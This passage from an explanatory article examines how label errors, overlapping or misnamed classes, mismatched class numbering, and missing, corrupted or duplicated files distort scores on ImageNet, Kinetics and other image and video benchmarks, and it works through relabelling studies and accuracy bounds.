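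Even the two relabellings of the full validation set often disagree. Guo compared ReaL and ReImageNet on the 48,912 images that ReImageNet's annotators were sure about. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of these images, but two unrelated relabellings with the same shares of wrong labels would agree on about 77%, because most labels are right under each. Guo counts 3,008 labels that are wrong under both, 4,448 only under ReaL and 2,402 only under ReImageNet, so fewer than a third of the labels that are wrong under at least one relabelling are wrong under both.

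Guo attributes ReaL's higher count mainly to the images for which its raters accepted none of the suggested classes. ReImageNet's annotators could add any object they noticed, even if no model had suggested it. Some errors that appear only in ReImageNet may be among the 25,111 images that ReaL's raters never saw. If the models had learned a mistake from the training labels, their predictions would have matched the incorrect original label, and the raters would not have been shown the image.

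So 12% is a reasonable estimate for the validation set as a whole, but the verdict on a single image is much less certain.

### How scores and ranks moved

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet class.

| Model | Family | Original labels | ReImageNet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% | +5.1 |
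| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 71.0% | 77.0% | +6.1 |
| Gemma 4 | multimodal language model | 69.5% | 74.9% | +5.4 |
| SigLIP | image–text model | 84.9% | 87.9% | +3.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | image–text model | 85.8% | 88.4% | +2.6 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | image–text model | 86.7% | 89.0% | +2.3 |
| DINOv3 | looks up similar training images | 86.5% | 87.7% | +1.2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | supervised classifier | 87.1% | 88.2% | +1.2 |
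| EfficientNet-L2 | supervised classifier | 89.8% | 90.5% | +0.7 |
| EVA-02 | supervised classifier | 91.3% | 91.4% | +0.05 |

Models that depend less on ImageNet's training labels gain more from relabelling. Multimodal language models still score far below the other models, partly because Volkov and colleagues did not give them a list of class names in the prompt. In Kisel and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 5.5 points higher on the original labels with such a list than without one.

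The changes were larger in the 625-class study. PaliGemma 2, a small multimodal language model, rose by 10.8 points, from 37.1% to 47.9%. GPT-4o rose by 6.0 points to 82.4%, while EVA-02 fell by 0.1. Of the 13 models, the first two and the last six kept their places, so the multimodal language models gained most without overtaking anyone. The changes of rank came in the middle:

| Model | Rank on original labels | Rank on corrected labels |
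|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-XL | 3 | 5 |
| DINOv3 | 4 | 7 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 5 | 3 |
| SigLIP 2 | 6 | 4 |
| SigLIP | 7 | 6 |

These ranks follow the scores. The published table reverses fourth and fifth place on the original labels, but the two models differ by only 0.04 points.

A model's score also depends heavily on which relabelling is used. EVA-02 scores 96.3% with Shankar and colleagues' labels, 91.4% with either ReaL or ReImageNet, and 84.7% with Tsipras and colleagues' labels. The sets of images differ, but EVA-02's accuracy on the original labels is nearly the same on all of them. A score on "corrected ImageNet labels" therefore means little unless the relabelling is named. All four relabellings, however, narrow EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4. The lead is about 19 points on the original labels, 18.1 with Shankar and colleagues' labels, 13.9 with ReaL, 13.7 with ReImageNet,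 and 10.9 with Tsipras and colleagues' labels.

Accuracies published before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. Noisy Student, which led the ReaL comparison in 2020, appears in the 2026 studies as EfficientNet-L2 and trails EVA-02. The 2020 and 2022 comparisons included no multimodal language models. Among such models, the ReImageNet scores of GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 have replaced the older results for GPT-4o and PaliGemma 2. OpenAI has since released newer models than GPT-5.4.

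### Learned habits or lenient scoring

Both Prague studies attribute the pattern to what supervised classifiers learned from the original labels. On this account, these classifiers lose credit when those labels are corrected, which offsets their gains. A simpler possible explanation is that the new scoring accepts several answers for many images, so a model with more wrong answers has more to gain.

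Beyer and colleagues had already found evidence in 2020 that models learn which object in a picture the label is likely to name. For 253 classes that often appear together with others, they calculated the score a model would get on the original labels by naming one of the correct objects at random. For "desktop computer", this was 30%, because most of these pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Noisy Student scored 71%, and even VGG-16, a much older and weaker network, scored 60%.

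We can split the score changes in the 625-class study into two parts to see how much each explanation contributes. Kisel and colleagues report how many images each model gets right under both sets of labels. An answer that was right before is still right if the relabelling kept the image's original label, so a model's losses are all on images whose label was replaced. We can calculate its gains on those images from its reported accuracy on them. The rest of the change comes from lenient scoring, which gives credit for naming another object in the picture or for any answer on an image with no ImageNet class.

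| Model | Total change | From replaced labels | From lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | +10.8 | +1.5 | +9.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | +7.9 | +0.9 | +7.1 |
| GPT-4o | +6.0 | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | +3.0 | −1.3 | +4.2 |
| DINOv3 | +1.4 | −2.4 | +3.8 |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | +1.3 | −2.5 | +3.8 |
| EVA-02 | −0.1 | −3.1 | +3.0 |

(The parts do not always add up exactly because of rounding.)

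Lenient scoring accounts for most or all of each model's rise. It benefits weaker models more mainly because they make more mistakes. It changed between 23% and 30% of wrong answers to correct for six of the seven models, and 15% for PaliGemma 2. PaliGemma 2's 10.8-point rise is therefore poor evidence that wrong labels had lowered its score. Some of those points come from images with no right answer, where any answer is counted as correct.

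The replaced labels, however, affect the model families differently. EVA-02 loses 3.1 points on them and GPT-4o has no net change, a gap that accounts for about half of the difference between their total changes. SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 have almost the same original score, but SigLIP 2 gains about 1.6 points more, and 1.2 of these points come from the replaced labels.

ReImageNet allows a stricter test on the 31,448 images that have only one label. The annotators confirmed the original label for 28,685 of these, on which EVA-02 scores 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scores 80.9%. They replaced the label for the other 2,763, on which GPT-5.4 leads by 46.1% to 35.6%. This reversal can't come from lenient scoring, because each image has only one accepted answer, and it also holds across model families. On the replaced labels, multimodal language models score about 46%, image–text models 43% to 44%, and models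 that rely on ImageNet's training labels 36% to 37%.

Multiple labels also don't explain why SigLIP 2 overtakes EfficientNetV2. The largest SigLIP 2 leads by 0.9 points on images with one label and by 0.5 on images with several. Extra labels generally do not make an image easy. GPT-5.4 scores 77.9% on images with one label and 79.0% on those with six or more, while EVA-02 scores 91.5% and 92.3%. Volkov and colleagues point out that images with many labels tend to be complicated scenes full of small objects, which cancels the advantage of having more acceptable answers.

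But the reversal on replaced labels has two other possible causes. First, some of the new labels are wrong, so a supervised classifier that gives the correct original label is marked wrong on those images. Second, the annotators saw suggestions from an image–text model, which may have biased them towards answers that similar models give. ReaL provides some evidence against the second cause, because none of the six models that suggested its labels was an image–text model, yet it narrows the gap between EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 by about as much as ReImageNet does.

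The best evidence for the first problem comes from 159 images in four classes of the weasel family. An expert had relabelled them for an earlier study, giving each image one label, and Kisel and colleagues tested their models on them. With the expert's labels, EVA-02's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 80.5%, and that of the largest SigLIP 2 rose from 67.9% to 91.8%. On the 112 images whose label the expert left unchanged, the two models score similarly, at 90% and 93%. On the 47 whose label changed, EVA-02 scores 57% and SigLIP 2 89%. This gap would be expected if EVA-02 had learned the errors from the training labels, but the researchers chose these classes because their labels were known to be bad, so the effect is probably much smaller elsewhere.

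Volkov and colleagues also tested the models on 38,628 crops from the photographs, each with one annotated object. To make the crops, they extended each object's box as far as possible without touching another box and discarded objects whose boxes already overlapped. EVA-02 leads the largest SigLIP 2 model by 2.4 points on whole images but trails it by 1.1 on the crops (77.8% against 78.9%). Its lead over Gemma 4, the only multimodal language model in this test, shrinks from 16 points to 12.

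The supervised classifiers' advantage thus shrinks even when each picture contains one annotated object. However, supervised classifiers also seem to lose more accuracy from the cropping itself. With tight crops around every object, EVA-02's accuracy fell by 33.5 points and the largest SigLIP 2's by 17.6. Volkov and colleagues think this is probably because supervised classifiers are trained on whole photographs and rarely on small, isolated objects. The crop results therefore suggest that lenient scoring isn't the full explanation, but they don't establish how much of the remaining difference comes from learned label errors.

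## Class lists, class numbers and filenames

A model's correct answer can count as wrong even when the annotator labelled the image correctly. This happens when two classes mean the same thing, when a class's name doesn't fit its images, or when the model and the label file number the classes differently.

### Classes that overlap

ImageNet-1k has one class for "laptop" and another for "notebook". WordNet defines a laptop as a portable computer small enough to use in your lap and a notebook as "a small compact portable computer", and people now use the two words interchangeably. For *Flaws of ImageNet*, Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, on the training images of both classes:

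| Original label | Predicted "laptop" | Predicted "notebook" | Predicted another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| laptop | 35.8% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| notebook | 17.2% | 65.8% | 17.0% |

If the two classes are equally large, OpenCLIP gets 50.8% of these images right. It would get 81.7% if either word counted.

Even a model that recognises every portable computer would have the same problem if nothing in the pictures shows which of the two labels an image has. If it always answers "laptop", it gets the 50 laptops in the validation set right and the 50 notebooks wrong. Choosing between the labels at random gives the same result on average. These 50 errors among 50,000 images lower its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

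In their 2026 study of multimodal language models, Kisel and colleagues treat 12 pairs of classes as equivalent. If the classes in each pair were indistinguishable, an otherwise perfect model would get 600 images wrong and score 98.8%. The highest achievable score is probably a little higher, because some images contain clues. A cash register can distinguish the inside of a bookshop from a library, and a well-known place or characteristic wildlife can distinguish a lakeshore from a seashore.

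The classes in some of these pairs had different meanings when the organisers chose them. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the images in that class show sunglasses. One of the two classes called "maillot" was supposed to contain tights for dancers and gymnasts, and the other one-piece swimsuits, but the images no longer show the difference. Printer and photocopier technology has changed, and many machines are now both.

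To avoid penalising swaps, Kisel and colleagues extend the set of accepted answers. If L is the set of labels for an image and E is the list of equivalent pairs, the accepted set is:

L* = L ∪ {b : {a, b} ∈ E for some a in L}

An answer counts as correct if it is one of the image's labels or the twin of one. The researchers apply this rule to both the original and the corrected labels, so the gains they report from relabelling don't include the gain from accepting synonyms. The rule can also make their scores on the original labels slightly higher than those from a standard evaluation.

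The rule works in both directions, which is not quite right when one class contains another, as "tub" contains "bathtub". Kisel and colleagues still put this pair on their list because the two classes contain mostly the same kind of image. For other such cases, Volkov and colleagues use a one-way rule, in which annotators choose the most specific class that fits and the broader class is then added automatically. "Mushroom" is therefore a correct answer for an agaric, a type of mushroom, but "agaric" is not correct for every mushroom. When two classes merely overlap, the annotators give both labels to an object that belongs to both, such as "cardigan" and "wool" for a woollen cardigan.

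ImageNet's organisers stated that no class overlapped with or contained another. To find exceptions, Kisel and colleagues took the classes on which EfficientNet-L2 made many errors, clustered them and reviewed the clusters by hand. They found 151 problematic classes in 48 groups. The groups include near-synonyms, classes that contain other classes, objects and their parts ("computer keyboard" and "space bar"), and things that mostly appear together ("anemone fish" and "sea anemone").

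OpenCLIP scored 73.5% on the validation images of these 151 classes and 86.6% on the rest. Overlap doesn't explain the whole gap, because the researchers had selected the classes from those on which another model performed poorly. *Bugs in the Data* reports similar problems among the 269 wild-animal classes, of which 11.9% overlap with others and 11.5% lack a clear definition, or roughly 30 classes in each case.

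### Names that don't fit the images

The validation images for "canoe" all show kayaks, which have no class of their own in ImageNet-1k. This affects a supervised classifier less, because it doesn't use class names and the training images for "canoe" also include many kayaks. But an image–text model has to match the picture to the word "canoe", and if it distinguishes kayaks from canoes, it may choose "paddle", another ImageNet class. OpenCLIP classified 48% of the images correctly with the name "canoe" and 100% with "kayak".

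OpenAI's CLIP team rewrote many of ImageNet's class names, and Kisel and colleagues later revised some of them. The first five rows of this table compare ImageNet's names with OpenAI's, and the rest compare OpenAI's names with those of Kisel and colleagues.

| Earlier name | OpenCLIP's accuracy | Later name | OpenCLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| sorrel | 0% | common sorrel horse | 98% |
| bluetick | 0% | Bluetick Coonhound | 78% |
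| redbone | 0% | Redbone Coonhound | 78% |
| rock beauty, Holocanthus tricolor | 22% | rock beauty fish | 96% |
| notebook, notebook computer | 16% | notebook computer | 66% |
| canoe | 48% | kayak | 100% |
| vespa | 42% | motor scooter | 82% |
| coffeemaker | 48% | coffeepot | 84% |
| sailboat | 76% | yawl (boat) | 100% |
| espresso machine | 50% | espresso machine | 72% |

"Sorrel" is a colour of horse, but the word more often refers to a plant. Accuracy for "espresso machine" rose by 22 points although its name stayed the same, because the model chooses among all the class names. After "coffeemaker" was renamed "coffeepot", the model presumably assigned fewer pictures of espresso machines to that class. Some of the improvement for "notebook computer" may have come at the expense of "laptop".

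The effect on the overall score is much smaller than these per-class gains, because each class makes up only 0.1% of the validation set. The ten gains in the table add up to 276 images, or about 0.55 points, not counting any losses in other classes. Kisel and colleagues also found their class names by trial and error, so the names may be partly tuned to these images.

*Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) examines a larger group of errors. The version of CLIP in that study had a top-1 accuracy of 64.2% on ImageNet and a top-5 accuracy of 89.4%. For 12,605 images, the correct name was therefore among its five best guesses but not first. The study identifies three problems with names:

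- A name can lack the general term. "Tusker" doesn't contain the word "elephant", so it can lose to "Asian elephant".
- A name can be too general. CLIP took most of the pictures in the class "balloon" for airships, and using the more specific name "hot-air balloon" often corrected this.
- Some names include an adjective and others don't, which may be why CLIP classified screws as "metal nail".

Better names could not recover all 12,605 images, because many ImageNet pictures show several objects or have a wrong label, and top-5 scoring also counts some of those images as correct. But the choice of names does affect the overall result. *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022) compares three lists of ImageNet class names and gets its best results with the list that people had edited to keep the classes distinct.

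Researchers can have a program learn better class names from labelled images instead of writing them by hand. In *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models* (2023), the learned name for the class "tricycle" in CODA 2.0, a dataset of driving scenes, was closest to "rickshaw", which describes the pictures better. But the learned name for "traffic light" was poor, because the examples showed only mobile traffic lights and some were wrongly labelled. Learned names can therefore reproduce a dataset's errors. They also change what the test measures, because the model then relies on information from the benchmark's labels as well as its general knowledge of words.

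Misleading names also affect benchmarks for segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. *Renovating Names in Open-Vocabulary Segmentation Benchmarks* (2024) used a language model to generate five to ten better names for each class from its original name and words in related image captions. The gap between the standard score and a more lenient one was much larger with the new names, which suggests that many of the apparent mistakes were harmless confusions between similar names.

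A new name has to describe the images actually in the class. WordNet defines "ear" as a spike of grain, but most of the images in that ImageNet class show corn on the cob or corn in other forms. Volkov and colleagues generally preferred to rename such classes rather than discard their images. However, they based the new names on the validation set and warn that the names may not fit the training images. For example, the training images for "kayak" show mainly canoes.

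### Names and numbers in a chatbot's answer

When Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full list of class names in their 2026 tests, 1,647 of its 31,250 replies were not on the list. About 35% of these contained only words from one of the listed names, as a reply of "notebook" would if the list had "notebook computer". Another 3% exactly matched names on OpenAI's list, although the prompt used a different list. GPT-4o may have seen OpenAI's list during training.

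We could avoid this problem by asking for a class number instead. The same researchers tried this on 625 images, one from each class they had relabelled, with a prompt that listed the number of every class next to its name. These are the scores on the original labels:

| Model | Answer as a number | Answer as a name |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 48.0% | 64.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 57.6% | 63.7% |
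| GPT-4o | 70.2% | 74.2% |

Both tests used the same pictures and classes, so LLaVA-OneVision's 35-point drop came from the answer format, not from worse object recognition. The difference between GPT-4o's scores amounts to only 25 images.

### Two ways of numbering ImageNet

A supervised classifier outputs a class number, which is useful only if the label file uses the same numbering. ImageNet's development kit, the organisers' package of labels and scoring tools, numbers the classes from 1 to 1,000 in its own order. Caffe, an early deep-learning library, sorts the WordNet identifiers as text and numbers them from 0 to 999. Its documentation includes a warning about this difference. PyTorch's folder loader also uses alphabetical order, according to a reply in the forum thread *Hi guys, where is the category file list for the models pre-trained*, so its numbering matches Caffe's if the folders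 are named by WordNet identifier. The ImageNet models in Keras use this order too.

The first image in the validation set shows a sea snake. The class number for sea snake is 490 in the development kit but 65 in Caffe, PyTorch and Keras, where 490 stands for chain mail. An evaluator who uses the development kit's labels without converting them will mark a model wrong for correctly answering 65 and right for answering 490. Subtracting 1 so that both lists start at 0 doesn't help, because 489 stands for chain-link fence in those libraries.

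Two unrelated orderings of 1,000 classes give the same number to only one class on average. A perfect model that uses one ordering and is scored with the other would therefore get about 0.1%, the same as random guessing. If the order is right but every number is off by one, a perfect model scores 0%. A weaker model might do slightly better, because classes with neighbouring numbers are often similar and it sometimes confuses them. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses", for example, are numbers 836 and 837.

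One such failure appears in the PyTorch forum thread *Imagenet Validation set corrupt?*, where a user reports a validation accuracy stuck at 1–2%, although the same model reached about 50% on another set of images. The second result suggests that the model had learned something and that the validation data or its labels were at fault, but it doesn't identify the cause. Another user, in *Issues with Dataloader for imagenet (should I use datasets.ImageFolder or datasets.ImageNet)?*, loaded the validation images but got "garbage" labels. The reply points out that PyTorch needs a separate subfolder for each class. The loader ran anyway because it doesn't check that the folders it finds are the right ones.

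Library developers can also publish wrong labels. In TensorFlow's collection of ready-to-use datasets, the version history for ImageNet lists "Fix validation labels" as the change in release 2.0.0. The entry gives no details, so the fault might have been in the numbering of every class or in a few individual labels. These would have very different effects on a score, so anyone comparing results from before and after that release would need to know which it was.

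### Folders in the wrong order

ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set that Recht and colleagues collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. It has ten images for each of the 1,000 classes. As the page for TensorFlow's *imagenet_v2* shows, the images are in folders named by class number, from 0 to 999, in the same order as PyTorch's.

The folder names are therefore correct, but a loader that sorts them as text puts them in this order:

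0, 1, 10, 100, 101, 102, …

Text sorting compares names one character at a time, so every name that begins with 1 comes before 2. There are 111 such names: 1, 10 to 19, and 100 to 199. Together with 0, they fill the first 112 places, which the loader numbers from 0 to 111. Folder 2 becomes class 112, so the loader labels the benchmark's great white sharks as conches. Folder 10 becomes class 2, so it labels bramblings, which are small birds, as great white sharks.

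Only folders 0, 1 and 990 to 999 keep their numbers. A perfect model is marked right on the 120 images in these 12 classes and wrong on the other 9,880, for a score of 1.2%. Reading each folder name as a number fixes this, as does adding leading zeros, so that 2 becomes 002. The forum thread *How to sort images in ImageFolder?* suggests the same solution for image files that load in the wrong order.

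Both numbering mistakes can happen together. In *Validating pretrained models (available in torchvision) on Imagenet validation set*, a fast.ai forum user describes sorting the validation images into 1,000 folders with the development kit's label file, then confirming that the folder names matched ImageNet's own numbers. But this check doesn't test whether those numbers match the model's. PyTorch's loader sorts folder names as text and numbers the classes by their position in that list. If the names had no leading zeros, the sea snake in folder 490 would become class 435, "bathtub".

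### Mistakes that leave a believable score

When a good model scores 1%, the evaluator will see that something is wrong and look for the cause. A mistake that affects only a few classes is harder to notice. For example, a program that converts a chatbot's answers into class numbers may use a table with one entry per name. If both kinds of crane are called "crane", the second entry overwrites the first, and all 50 validation images of one kind count as wrong. This lowers a perfect model's score by 0.1 percentage points. If the table also shortens both swimwear classes to "maillot", the score drops by another 0.1.

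Test sets that use only some of ImageNet's classes need a table to convert between their own class numbers and ImageNet's. ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, covers 200 of the 1,000 classes. A loader will typically number its folders from 0 to 199, while the model outputs numbers from 0 to 999. Without a conversion table, nearly every answer is wrong and the evaluator will notice. But if the table lacks only the entry for the 191st class, each later entry moves up one place, and only the last ten classes are wrong. If the classes were equal in size and difficulty, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 76%, which looks like an ordinary result for a slightly weaker model.

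Evaluators must also decide whether the model may choose from all 1,000 classes or only the 200 in the test. Limiting it to the 200 makes the task easier because it rules out many wrong answers. Both options are reasonable, but laboratories that choose differently will get different scores for the same model.

ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places, is harder to convert because it has its own class list. Of its 313 classes, 113 correspond to ImageNet classes, some to more than one. ObjectNet's "bicycle", for example, covers both "mountain bike" and "tandem bicycle" in ImageNet. If the table includes only one of them, a model that correctly gives the other is marked wrong. The part of ObjectNet that Volkov and colleagues used has 18,574 images, or about 164 for each shared class, so one wrong entry lowers a perfect model's accuracy by about 0.9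 percentage points.

If a laboratory tests all its models with the same faulty table, each model loses the points it would have scored on the affected classes. Models with similar strengths lose similar amounts, so their ranking usually stays the same. The greater danger is comparing one of these scores with a published score that someone else calculated with a correct table.

Some datasets store their labels in the filenames instead of a label file. In UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 face photographs, the filenames list the person's age, a digit for gender, a digit for race, and the date and time, separated by underscores. A few names lack one of these fields. If a name has the age, a single digit and then the date, a program that reads the fields in order will read the digit as the gender and the date as the race. The date is far too large to be a valid race code, so a program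 that checks the race will probably stop with an error. A program that needs only the gender will accept the digit, even if it is actually the race code. Because few names are incomplete, the mistake hardly changes the score.

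## Missing, corrupted and duplicated files

A program that evaluates a model has to open every test image, and sometimes a file is empty, damaged or absent. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 images, 300 of the files are unreadable, and a model gets 80% of the other 9,700 right, which is 7,760 images. The score depends on what the program does with the 300:

| Treatment of unreadable files | Score |
|---|---|
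| Stop with an error | none |
| Skip them | 80.0% |
| Count them as wrong | 77.6% |
| Substitute a blank image | about 77.6% |

Suppose a model classifies 80% of images correctly, but 300 of the 10,000 images in a test set are missing. If the evaluation program substitutes blank images, the model predicts the same class for all of them and is correct only when a missing image happens to have that label. With 1,000 equally common classes, this adds less than one correct answer on average, and the score is about 77.6%. With ten classes, it adds about 30, which raises the score to 77.9%. Some programs load another test image in place of each missing one. They still report about 80% on 10,000 answers, although they have tested some images twice and others never.

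A script that stops at a corrupted file is inconvenient, but it makes the user notice the problem. In the PyTorch forum thread *Corrupted images in ImageNet*, a user's script ran normally on the validation set but stopped at a zero-byte training file. Every file in that class was empty. The downloaded archive had the right checksum, so the damage probably happened when the user unpacked it.

Other failures are easier to miss. The blog post *Cleaning the Imagenet Dataset, collected notes* warns that an unexpected file format can cause "workers silently dying". Workers are parallel processes that load images. If the program continues without one, it may also skip readable images assigned to that worker.

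### Bounds on the full score

Even without the missing images, we can work out how far they could change the score. Let n be the number of images in the full test set, m the number missing, and a the accuracy on the rest. The model got a(n − m) images right, and it could have got anywhere from none to all of the m missing images right. So:

a(n − m)/n ≤ full accuracy ≤ a(n − m)/n + m/n

In the example, the full accuracy lies between 77.6% and 80.6%. The range is always m/n wide, however good the model is.

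If the 300 files are a random sample, the model would get about 80% of them right too. Its accuracy on the full set would then probably be near 80%, with a 95% margin of only ±0.14 points. The bounds matter when we can't assume the sample is random.

When two models run on the same incomplete copy, the gap between them is usually more reliable than either score. Only missing images that exactly one of the models would get right can favour one over the other. In the study by Mania's group, the average pair of ImageNet classifiers had 15% of such images. At that rate, 45 of the 300 missing images could affect the comparison, by at most 0.45 points. This limit doesn't apply if one laboratory skips the missing files and the other counts them as wrong, in which case the same model gets scores 2.4 points apart.

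### Files that go missing together

Missing files often have something in common. The PyTorch user lost one whole class. In *Some images are corrupt*, niksss (2022) reported about 93 corrupt images in a competition hosted on CodaLab that year. Most had "medieval" in the filename, and some were in the validation set. If medieval pictures are harder than the others, skipping them raises every score. An organiser suggested sorting the files out by hand or downloading an updated version without them, so different teams may have ended up with different validation sets.

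ImageNet gives a rough measure of how much a non-random omission can change a score. Its 2014 development kit lists 1,762 validation images whose boxes, or perhaps labels, are too ambiguous or wrong. The blog post's author compared a score on all 50,000 images with published scores that excluded these, and later estimated that the exclusion changed the score by about 0.3 points. Excluding 1,762 random images would rarely change a score of around 80% by more than 0.07 points. A change of 0.3 points means that accuracy on the listed images differs from accuracy on the rest by about 8.5 points. The author thinks the list was meant for object detection and advises using all 50,000 images for classification.

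### Damaged files in ImageNet

The best-known damaged or unusual files in ImageNet-1k are training images, so they affect a test score only through what a model learns from them. According to the same blog post, one file with the ending ".JPEG" is actually a PNG, and a program that expects a JPEG stops with an error. Another 22 images store their colours in CMYK, a colour format for printing that many decoders can't handle. The PNG and all the files on the commonly used list of the 22 have training filenames. TensorFlow later converted the PNG and fixed the colours of "~12" CMYK images in its own version of the dataset, without explaining the lower number.

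A training image can also open normally at first but fail to open after it is resized and saved. The Hugging Face discussion *2552th image has an enormous ICC profile (1.5MB)* describes an image with an unusually large colour profile, the metadata programs use to display colours. When the user francois-rozet resized the dataset's images, Hugging Face's software saved them as PNG files and copied the profile into the new files. Pillow, a common Python image library, then failed to open the resized copy of this image. Deleting the profile before saving solves the problem.

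These 24 files make up about 0.002% of the training images, so dropping them would hardly change what a model learns and would do less harm than a crash during training.

The corrupted test images, by contrast, can affect a score directly. Hugging Face's copy includes a patch dated October 10, 2019, but TensorFlow's users have to download it and overwrite the old files themselves. The patch replaces only a few of the 100,000 test images, and ten images would account for 0.01 percentage points of a score. The patch does not affect validation scores.

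Datasets gathered from the web contain more broken files. *Tips and Tricks for Webly-Supervised Fine-Grained Recognition* (2020) describes a competition whose organisers collected about 558,000 training images through a search engine. Before the competition, they deleted every image that Pillow could not open or convert to ordinary colour, which left 557,169, so everyone started with the same files.

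### Test sets made of links

Some benchmarks contain only web addresses, often because the organisers don't own the pictures. Each user has to download the files, and fewer remain online over time. The best-documented case is Kinetics, a family of datasets of ten-second YouTube clips of human actions. Its first version, Kinetics-400, was released in 2017 with 400 classes.

Kinetics' makers, Smaira, Carreira and colleagues (2020), in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset*, checked how many clips were still available on October 14, 2020:

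| Version | Original test clips | Still available | Original validation clips | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 40,000 | 35,400 | 20,000 | 18,059 |
| Kinetics-600 | 60,000 | 56,703 | 30,000 | 28,366 |
| Kinetics-700 | 70,000 | 67,302 | 35,000 | 34,056 |

The losses were uneven across classes. Voxel51's *Kinetics 400* documentation states that every class began with at least 400 clips. By October 2020, the dataset had lost 11% of its clips overall, but the smallest class had only 303 left, so it had lost at least 24%.

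*MoViNets* (2021) estimates that each Kinetics dataset loses about 4% of its clips per year. The rate depends on who posted the videos. *HAPACT* (2026), a benchmark of film scenes, cites a count in which Movieclips, a YouTube channel for film excerpts, lost only 0.3% of its videos in eight months of 2020.

Missing files can also affect some tasks in a benchmark more than others. *CineMME* (2026), a video benchmark, checked all 975 of its source videos in July 2026 and found 50 unavailable. This removed 1.6% of the multiple-choice questions, 4.4% of the open-ended questions and 6.0% of the videos for the grounding task. An overall score that combines the three tasks would therefore weight them slightly differently than before.

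The number of Kinetics-400 clips a laboratory has depends on how it obtained them as well as when. *MoViNets* reports 17,686 validation clips in September 2020, fewer than Smaira and colleagues found a month later, possibly because some videos play only in certain countries or for logged-in users. Laboratories also use archived copies, which are more complete. *Performance Evaluation of Action Recognition Models on Low Quality Videos* (2022) used 19,880 validation clips from one archive. MMAction2's *Preparing Kinetics-[400/600/700]*, the documentation of a software library, lists 19,796 in its own copy and warns that other copies may differ.

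Some files were never in the public release. *SynthForensics* (2026) compares how many synthetic videos several benchmarks declare with how many can be downloaded from them. DeepAction releases 2,600 of its 3,100 declared videos. GenVidBench distributes 142,968 of more than 6.3 million, and the rest come from an older dataset.

*Theia* (2026), which captions photographs from a dataset of disaster and accident scenes, warns that a downloader can also save a website's error page under an image's filename. Its own downloader checks each file before giving it its final name, and replaces each dead link with another from a pool of 1.7 million until it has exactly 100,000 images. Replacing images is reasonable for training data, but in a test set it would hide the loss, because two laboratories could both have 100,000 images without having the same ones.

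### Scores on shrunken copies

*Evolving Space-Time Neural Architectures for Videos* (2018) shows how scores changed as Kinetics-400 shrank, losing 8% of its training and validation videos by November 2018. The I3D model scored 74.1% on the original version and 72.6% on the smaller one, while S3D-G fell from 77.2% to 76.2%. We can't attribute the whole drop to the missing test clips, because the models also had fewer clips to learn from. In Smaira and colleagues' experiments on a later version, raising the number of training clips per class from 500 to 600 improved a version of I3D by 2.4 points. At that rate, losing 8% of the training data would lower the score by about one point.

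A larger and stranger change appears in *VidConv* (2022), which tested existing models on an archived copy of Kinetics-600:

| Model | Published score | Score on the archived copy |
|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | 79.1% | 84.6% |
| Swin-B | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| UniFormer-B (16 frames) | 84.0% | 83.3% |

UniFormer-B led TimeSformer by 4.9 points in the published scores but trails it by 1.3 on the archived copy. Missing clips are unlikely to explain the reversal. If the archived copy had lost 7% of the validation clips, as MMAction2's copy had, TimeSformer could have gained 5.5 points only if it had been wrong on about 94% of the lost clips. The evaluation code might differ, or the archived validation set might contain clips that some of the models were trained on. *VidConv* does not isolate the cause.

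Birdsnap, a set of links to photographs of 500 bird species, has lost a much larger share of its test images. Korsch, Bodesheim and Denzler (2020), in *End-to-end Learning of a Fisher Vector Encoding for Part Features*, obtained only 1,912 of the 2,443. Their method scored 87.02% on these, which they reported as an improvement of about 2.7 points over an earlier model's published 84.3%. With 22% of the images missing, their score on the full test set could be anywhere between 68.1% and 89.8%. If the images had gone missing at random, the margin of error would be only ±0.7 points and the lead would probably hold, but we don't know that they did. The earlier score may also come from an incomplete copy. Their method's lead over their own baseline is more reliable because the baseline's 83.67% was measured on the same images.

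*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, used 2,149 Birdsnap test images, more than the Jena group had found the year before. The paper notes that these were the images available online at the time.

Researchers have dealt with this in several ways. The *MoViNets* team reported scores on the clips that remained, published the counts, and acknowledged that comparison with older work was difficult. *PatchBlender* (2022), which presents a method for video models, trained both the new model and its baseline on the same copy, as Korsch and colleagues did. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) uses an archived copy and comes with a list of the samples missing from it, so others can leave out the same ones.

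Benchmark makers can also try to slow the decay. *VisoGender* (2023), a benchmark of linked photographs for measuring gender bias, promised to test the links every six months and to check a random sample of the images in case a link now leads to a different picture. The maintainers of *Public Domain 12M* (2024), a collection of captioned images for training, believe the images are free of copyright, so they store the images themselves. If they have to remove an image, they replace it with a similar one, which keeps the dataset the same size but changes its contents.

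Links and checksums can't restore a lost image. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) lists both for all 12,519 of its images, but nobody else can currently rebuild the full set because the researchers have not released some of the images and 846 no longer have a known source address. They did publish each model's prediction for every image, so others can still recalculate the scores, including on any subset that survives.

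### The same image twice

A duplicate is one image under two filenames. If one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a model can answer correctly by having memorized the training copy. If both are in the test set, the image counts twice in the score.

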